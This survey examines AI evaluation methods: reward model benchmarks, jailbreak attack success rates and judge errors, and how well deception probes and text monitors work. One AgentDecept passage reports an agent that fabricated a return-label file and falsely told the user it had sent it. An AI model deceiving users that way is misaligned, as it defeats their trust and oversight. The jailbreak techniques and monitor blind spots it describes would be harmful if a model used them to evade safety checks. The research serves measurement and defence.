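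A mismatch in lineage hurt more than a low benchmark score. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but produced policies that scored 54.5% to 56.4%. In the cleanest comparison, the reward models differed only in their starting model and shared the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based reward model scored 69.4% on the benchmark and its policy scored 56.4%, while two Tulu-based reward models scored about 60% and their policies scored 59.5% and 60.3%. Sharing an ancestor was not enough to avoid the mismatch, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the same Llama base model.

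Differences in reward scale may explain part of this gap. The main runs all used the same β, which acts as a weaker penalty for a reward model with larger margins. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a β of 0.0325 and the gap remained, but that change is equivalent to rescaling the rewards by a factor of only about 1.5. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

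### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer another reason why accuracy predicts training results poorly. A policy learns from the differences between the rewards of responses it is likely to write. If those rewards are almost equal, it gets little indication of which way to change, even if the reward model puts every response in the right order. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance:

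Var[r] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. If the policy writes just two responses, each half the time, a margin of 1 gives a variance of 0.25 and a margin of 10 gives 25. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var[r]^(−1/3), with other factors held constant. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, so they also ran experiments with standard algorithms. They used ArmoRM as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order.

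| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM, the true reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall as they exploited the reward model's errors.

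After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them to be accurate but slow, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful. They point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection.

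Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the policy, which a leaderboard with a single ranking cannot show.

### Ten reward heads and min-max normalisation

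Reward models trained on the same data can disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, then froze everything except its final layer. They added nine more final layers, or heads, and trained all ten on about 50,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, the variance of the ten rewards for the same response ranged from about 3 to 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a difference of 2 between the rewards for two responses is enough to predict that the higher-scoring one will be preferred 88% of the time.

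Constant offsets cannot explain all of the variation between heads. Banerjee and colleagues removed any offset by subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, and the resulting margins still varied substantially. They conclude that the heads learned different preferences. That may be true, but differences in scale would also produce this variation. If one head's rewards were exactly twice another's, their margins would differ on every item, even though both heads always scored the same response higher. Counting how often the heads rank the responses differently would distinguish the two explanations.

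The experiment may also be a poor guide to fully separate reward models. The heads share all the other layers, which probably makes them more alike. But they trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variation could come from their random starting values.

A common remedy for differing scales is min-max normalisation, which maps a reward model's lowest score in a data set to 0 and its highest to 1:

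s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

If one reward model's scores are simply a shifted and positively scaled copy of another's across the whole data set, this makes them identical. It does not remove constants that differ between prompts. In this invented example, models A and B make the same Bradley-Terry predictions, but B adds 7 to every response to prompt 2:

| Response | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
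|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Prompt 1, worse | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt 2, better | 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt 2, worse | 1 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Before normalisation, both models had a margin of 2 on each prompt. Afterwards, A's margins are 0.67 and B's are 0.20, so normalisation created the difference. One extreme score has a similar effect. If A also scored a nonsensical response at −27, its range would grow from 3 to 30 and its margins would shrink to 0.07.

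Normalising scores separately for each prompt would remove the constants, but with two responses the scores would always be 0 and 1, whatever the margin. Ranking responses within each prompt also loses the margins, but ranks, unlike normalised scores, don't appear to preserve them. Malik and colleagues used ranks to compare how reward models score text from different language models, and found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives.

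Even perfect normalisation would not make reward models equally good for training. Razin and colleagues' rewards were already on one scale, and their variances still ranged from 0.111 to 0.630.

### Reward models against judges

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models with a judge on the cases where the reward models disagreed most. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and normalised each reward model's scores with the min-max formula. For every two reward models A and B, they then selected the ten pairs of responses, a₁ and a₂, with the largest values of

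|[s′_A(a₁) − s′_A(a₂)] − [s′_B(a₁) − s′_B(a₂)]|

This gave 450 comparisons, which they submitted to Claude Sonnet 4. The results look very different from RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (%) | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0 |
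| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1 |

The leader on RewardBench 2 came last of the ten, agreeing with the judge 24.9% of the time. This rate covers cases where two reward models chose opposite responses, so the judge could agree with only one of them, and the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. The 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

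The choice of judge probably matters little here. On 200 of the disputed pairs, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with one another 94.5% to 96.0% of the time, and each agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time.

Normalisation could matter more. If a few extreme scores compress B's margins almost to zero, the formula selects the pairs where A's margin is largest, which are those where A is most confident and so perhaps most often right. Luo and colleagues varied the judge, the random seed and the number of pairs, but not the normalisation. The reshuffled ranking is therefore good evidence that RewardBench 2 misses some large disagreements, but weaker evidence about which reward model is best.

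Agreement is also harder to interpret when a question has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four judges. The correlations fell substantially for responses of similar quality and for responses that annotators disagreed about. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range, as they did for the 17 reward models without the three weakest. But averaging hides real differences between people. If half the annotators give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a reward model that predicts the average of 3 matches none of their ratings.

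## Attack success rates and the use of one judge for different models

A judge that often disagrees with people can still compare two models fairly if it makes the same errors on both. Safety researchers rely on this assumption whenever they use one judge to compare how well several models resist attacks, but there is good evidence that a judge's errors often differ between models.

An attack, or jailbreak, is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, for example by rewording the request or setting it inside a story. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack succeeded. Developers and researchers cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack is stronger than the rest.

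### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that can't be observed directly, the probability that an attack on a certain kind of request actually produces a harmful response. To define that probability, an evaluator has to specify what counts as a harmful response, what population the requests come from, and conditions such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts count.

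Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They find that published comparisons of attacks often fail the first condition, which they liken to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a mismatch that adding more patients would not fix.

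### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Measurement validity depends heavily on the judge. Let p be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. With one attempt per request, the expected rate is

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. The error rates below follow from their figures:

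| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, p | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge flags its responses more readily.

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for p:

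p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting with each system's own error rates gives 0.50 for both. Correcting with the judge's average rates of 0.83 and 0.23 gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, which they say studies rarely do.

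Researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that two judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the difference between their observed rates is (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B). The ranking is then correct as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, but the observed gap is smaller than the true one.

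### Counting attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for a method that varies a model's sampling settings, compared with 31% for an established attack, but their method had 392 attempts per request and the established attack had one.

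The single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate over many attempts. Suppose attacks on model X always succeed for 20 of 100 requests and never for the other 80, while each attack on model Y has a 20% chance of success, whatever the request. Both models score 20% with one attempt. With 50 attempts, X still scores 20% and Y scores almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they raised the temperature of Llama 2 models. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

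They also asked Llama 2 7B the same 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without any attack, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but an elaborate attack needs to beat simple repetition before its success can be attributed to the attack itself.

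More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never produces anything harmful will have an attack success rate of about 39% over 50 attempts.

Real successes and false alarms are hard to separate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one attempt each, none succeeded under any of three judges. With 100 attempts each, the success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a larger language model. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore probably exposed some unsafe behaviour, but the phrase check gave a rate more than twice the researcher's estimate.

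The number of responses allowed per request can also determine which attack looks better. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request in a fictional scene with one that keeps rephrasing it. The fictional attack scored 32% with one response per request, and the rephrasing attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five, the fictional attack scored 66% and the rephrasing attack 16%. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

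### Choosing the requests

A success rate also depends on which requests the evaluator picks. The 160 plain requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was above 80%, but not all of the requests were harmful. For example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

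Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in the other seven. Several of the requests were only questions about whether the model could do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had concluded that attacks were especially successful in this category despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but a model does not fail a safety test by answering a permitted question.

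Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If the requests about crime are blunt and those about hate speech are subtle, a higher rate for hate speech may only reflect the wording. The comparison would mean more if both sets were representative samples of what users ask.

### The search for a standard judge

Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. *HarmBench* (2024) was one of two projects released in February 2024 that tried to replace such improvised checks with a common standard. It combined a fixed set of harmful behaviours with a shared scoring procedure and tested 18 attack methods against 33 models. Its judge is a classifier trained to approximate human verdicts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*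 (2026) describes the classifier's agreement with people as comparable to GPT-4's.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, focused on responses that don't refuse but don't help either. They found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human verdicts, partly because attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. Their judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

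(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer that is entirely vague and unconvincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 0.625.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the definition of success matters. They ran eight attacks on three open models and applied three judges, one of which was Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions and a threshold of 0.5. Three of the attacks translated the request into a less common language, set it in fiction, or added persuasive arguments:

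| Judge | What counts as success | Translation (%) | Fiction (%) | Persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | No listed refusal phrase | 96.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | A specific, convincing answer | 2.7 | 37.3 | 52.7 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase check and last under Qwen3-30B. The main reason seems to be that models often translated the request back into English instead of carrying it out. Vicuna did this in 31 of its 50 final responses, and a translated request contains no refusal phrase. The classifier was far more lenient than Qwen3-30B on translation and far harsher on fiction, so it isn't simply stricter.

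Using the same judge everywhere removes one source of disagreement but not the judge's bias. JailbreakBench, another benchmark from 2024, adopted the safety classifier Llama Guard as its standard judge. *JailbreakEval* (2024) acknowledges that this judges all attacks by the same rule, but argues that Llama Guard could still be biased for or against particular attacks.

### One judge for eight models

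MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has documented its judge in more detail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreak attacks. The same set of judge models, with fixed instructions, scored every response against a numbered version of a harm standard that MLCommons also uses for ordinary safety tests. Under this standard, the judges assess separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, so a response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it still counts as unsafe.

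The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Maple and colleagues also reported that the judge missed 16.4% of the responses that humans labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe.

Those figures can't all apply to the same kind of response. By the formula above, a judge with a false-positive rate of 37.9% should label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark reported 18.65%. Correcting that score with the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −42%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the sample used to check it, perhaps because that sample contained fewer plain refusals. Publishing the error rates made this mismatch visible, but those rates can't be used to correct the scores.

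The benchmark also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues expect this to offset part of the judge error that all models share, though they warn that error may vary between models and attacks. Even if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, they don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the reference model's true unsafe rate is 10%, another model's is 20%, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both. The observed rates are 18% and 26%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.44. On the benchmark's scale, that moves the second model from "Fair" to "Good".

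Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with an attack than without one. They may have recognised the attacks, or failed to understand the altered requests, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't read. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a sign of safety.

### Human labels as a check

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge and human verdicts on a larger set of 6,642 responses from four open models, all of which a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. They counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, so a stricter human standard for harm is unlikely to explain the difference.

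Four other judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of model and attack. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. Accuracy also varied with the type of harm.

The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip is too broad, because the sample left out every response the StrongREJECT judge had marked as safe. Most of those responses were probably plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that flags are often wrong, at a rate that depends on the attack. Some attacks make thousands of attempts or use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, so they can exploit the judge's errors, much as a policy can exploit a reward model's.

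To correct for this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for missed successes, because the result equals TPR × p. For systems A and B above, the corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.45. The gap between them is smaller than the gap between the reported rates of 0.46 and 0.60, but the true rates are equal.

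### When the judge changes

Judges also change because their makers withdraw them or because evaluators find better ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed a comparison between two Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The problem also affects benchmarks of general answer quality. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) puts four of them behind one interface, where a user can change the judge with a single option. In these benchmarks, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. JudgeArena keeps the original questions but by default replaces the judging instructions with its own tuned version, which asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. It multiplies the difference between the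 two scores by 0.3 and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the result into a preference. If answer B gets 8 and answer A gets 6, the preference for B is 0.65, whereas a judge asked for a verdict would name B as the winner. Lushtaku and colleagues state that the scores are not directly comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, although each run saves the settings needed to repeat it.

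Changing the judge can make results incomparable even when the new judge is as good as the old one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, agreement with human preferences (Cohen's κ) was 0.17 under the tuned instructions and 0.16 under Arena-Hard's original instructions. Both values are low, but the task is subjective, and Lushtaku and colleagues reached only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 examples themselves.

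Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) had to replace judges when they reproduced three benchmarks of mental health support in *CARE-MH*. For one benchmark, the original judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, were no longer available, so they used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the same answers. The newer judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores for empathy and active listening fell most, and safety scores changed less. A developer comparing a new model's score from the newer judges with the old published scores could mistake stricter judging for a decline in quality.

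Rankings held up better. The three benchmarks' sets of judges largely agreed on which models were best and worst, and mostly differed over models with similar scores. Sprigler and colleagues also had two judges apply one shared set of criteria to the same answers. Four of the models show the pattern (overall quality out of 10):

| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Llama 3.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
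| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | 6.30 | 8.19 |
| ChatPsychiatrist | 3.09 | 7.38 |
| Samantha-v1.11 | 2.72 | 7.65 |
| LLaMA2 | 1.57 | 3.54 |

Both judges put Mistral first and LLaMA2 last, but they disagree about the order of the two in between.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A judge that makes errors could still show whether models are getting safer if its errors stay the same from model to model, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. The formula for the difference between two rates supports this. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee that the errors stay the same. A fair comparison doesn't always need the same procedure either, since comparing toxic speech in English and French takes a common definition but different tests.

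The judge has to be fixed in every detail, including its weights, instructions, sampling settings and threshold. Specifying a product name such as "GPT-4o" isn't enough to fix the judge, because the company behind it can update or retire the model. Evaluators can avoid that risk by using open weights and saving a copy. Evidence that the old judge was accurate doesn't show that a new one is, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge about their own replacement of StrongREJECT's original judge with Qwen3-30B.

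The requests, attacks and number of attempts must also stay the same. MLCommons reported an average rise in unsafe responses of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average rise was still about 21 points.

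Even if all of this is fixed, the judge's errors can change because new models write differently. Suppose the true success rate stays at 20% and the judge's true-positive rate at 90%, but its false-positive rate rises from 10% on old models to 15% on new ones. The observed rate then rises from 26% to 30%, and the new models look less safe. Detecting that five-point rise in the false-positive rate four times out of five would take nearly 700 human-labelled harmless responses from each generation. MLCommons had 859 labelled responses in total, or about 72 for each of 12 models, so this check is practical for a few broad groups of models but hardly for each one.

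A fair comparison also requires that developers have not tuned their models to the judge. MLCommons therefore keeps its judge's components and instructions private, but offers access to authorised reviewers. This protects future comparisons but prevents most outsiders from rerunning the scoring.

If a benchmark's judge has to be replaced, the new judge can score the old models' saved responses so that old and new results stay comparable. Adding a constant to the old scores won't work, because a change of judge can shift each model's score by a different amount. In the mental health comparison, switching from Gemini to Llama raised Mistral's score by 1.89 points and Samantha's by 4.93.

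## Deception probes and text monitors on the same transcripts

Text monitors and probes can both serve as deception detectors. A text monitor can use only the text it receives, while a probe reads the model's activations, which may carry information that the model never writes down. Both fit easily behind one interface that takes a transcript and returns a suspicion score. A shared interface makes them simple to run side by side, but it hides most of what determines the scores.

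### Building a linear probe

To build a probe, researchers collect contrasting examples, usually honest and deceptive responses with labels. They run the examples through a language model and save the activations at each token as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns that list into a probability:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training finds weights w and a constant b that give deceptive examples high values and honest ones low values. It does not change the language model.

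The researchers also have to choose a layer, because a language model processes text in dozens of successive layers, each with its own activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model.

A response has many tokens, so the probe's builders need a rule for combining them into one score. Moustafa and colleagues average the activations over the response, which for a linear probe is the same as averaging the values of w·h + b. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, take the highest token score instead. For example, if a response has five tokens with values of −2, −2, 3, −2 and −2, the average is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, while the maximum is 3, which gives 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag this response only if it used the maximum.

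Taking the maximum token score helps find one false sentence in a long honest report, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long texts. If each honest token independently has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, an honest response of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 63% chance.

### What a shared score leaves out

A text monitor is a judge that rates how suspicious an agent's behaviour looks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave their monitors the user's task, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results of earlier calls. The monitors did not receive the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. Each monitor wrote an assessment that ended with a score from 0 to 100.

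| | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Whichever parts of the transcript the evaluator includes |
| Choices that set the score | Training examples, layer, pooling rule | Grader model, instructions, amount of context |
| Raw output | A position on a learned scale | A rating, usually with written reasons |
| Unit scored | A token, turn, step or whole transcript | A step or whole transcript |
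| Typical reason for a missing score | Nobody has access to the weights | The monitor refuses or runs out of space |

An interface that accepts only a transcript also drops the identity of the model that wrote it. For one test of lie detectors, researchers trained models to know a user's gender and keep it secret. If such a model says it does not know the user's gender, it is lying, but the same sentence from the original model is true. Any score computed from the text alone must be the same for both, but a probe can score them differently because it reads activations, which come from two different sets of weights.

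A probe can have better access to a model's beliefs than a text monitor only if the activations come from the model that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts by other models through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained their probes on its activations. Those probes can use only the transcript and how GLM processes it, so they have no better access to the original model's beliefs than a text monitor does. A field labelled "probe score" would not show which model's activations the probe used.

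### Ranking quality and thresholds

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random deceptive transcript gets a higher score than a random honest one, with ties counting half:

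AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the deceptive transcript's score and s⁻ is the honest one's. Suppose two deceptive transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a deceptive transcript with an honest one, and the deceptive transcript scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

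AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a monitor's ratings from 0 to 100 with a probe's unbounded values. But it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. On one set of lies, three of Moustafa and colleagues' probes had nearly the same AUROC, between 0.62 and 0.64. At the default threshold of 0.5, they caught 96%, 39% and 0% of the lies.

### Liars' Bench

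*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on a wider range of lies than simple false statements. Its responses come from open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The benchmark classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world, the model itself or something in its context.

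Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of its datasets. The table gives their results for an ordinary linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1:

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Claiming, on instruction, a trait the model believes it lacks, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
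| Harm-Pressure Choice | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong, when a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity comes in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying knowledge of how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Kretschmar and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own baselines, which included linear probes on an early layer. Detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. One of their probes had an AUROC of only 0.12 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report for Llama 3.3 70B.

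An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe scores the honest response above the lie 87% of the time. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87 on this dataset, but would lower the early-layer AUROC on Convincing Game from 0.76 to 0.24. For a new kind of lie, someone would need labelled examples to know whether to reverse the scores.

Moustafa and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Alternatively, the probe may have learned something simpler, such as whether a response sounds harmful. In this dataset, the lie is a harmless-sounding denial, and the honest response admits to dangerous knowledge.

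### Lie type, depth and sparsity

The July 2026 follow-up tested several explanations for such failures. Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, to the probes' training data. Using a later layer improved results on Convincing Game and Gender Secret but worsened them on the two harm-pressure datasets. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the linear probe went from better than chance to well below it when the layer changed.

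More complex probes helped only in some cases. A probe that separates a sentence's truth from whether it is affirmative or negative raised the AUROC for Gender Secret from 0.56 to 0.61 at the later layer. A probe that also used products of pairs of activations did worse than the linear probe on most datasets.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. If one of those features tracked deception, a probe should detect it more easily. Moustafa and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 27B, with 131,072 features from one layer. A linear probe on these features had the same AUROC as one on ordinary activations on two datasets, and scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the other two.

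The type of lie in the training data mattered, but no type was best on every dataset. At the early layer, exaggerations worked best for Convincing Game, fabrications for Harm-Pressure Choice and omissions for Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report. For Gender Secret, leaving out DolusChat worked best. Mixing all three types never gave the best result. The individual rankings are weak evidence because Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests and sampled only two layers. However, the results vary widely between datasets, which is hard to attribute to noise.

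They also trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. Its AUROC was 1.00 on the first two datasets, 0.75 to 0.82 on Harm-Pressure Choice and about 0.95 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two groups within a dataset. But the probe could be using any regular difference between the groups, such as one denying something and the other admitting it.

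### AgentDecept and rare deception

AgentDecept tests whether agents report their work honestly. It has 477 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each with a source of pressure, such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user that the label was unreadable. Another, which scored higher on task completion, wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label.

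Zhang and colleagues tested nine models. Their judge found no deception in Claude Opus 5's 472 classified transcripts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 114 of 459, or 24.8%.

On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim, had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The AUROC can still be high because false-positive rates below 2% account for only 2% of the area under the curve, so poor detection in that range lowers it very little.

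These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 37 deceptive transcripts. The 56.8% is 21 transcripts (95% confidence interval roughly 41% to 71%), and the 18.9% is seven (roughly 9% to 34%). A broader version that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

If a share π of all transcripts is deceptive, the precision of a detector's flags is

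precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 transcripts contain 100 deceptive ones. Treating the published false-positive rates as rates per transcript gives these results:

| False-positive rate | Deceptive transcripts caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 of 100 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 of 100 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 of 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

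The strictest threshold has the lowest precision, because tightening it from 2% to 1% halves the false flags but loses two-thirds of the correct ones. In the test set, where 11% of transcripts were deceptive, the 2% threshold would give a precision of about 78%.

A precision of 2.8% could still help decide which transcripts people should read. Reviewers would find one deceptive transcript in about 36 flagged ones, compared with one in 1,000 chosen at random. But this precision would be a poor basis for automatically stopping an agent.

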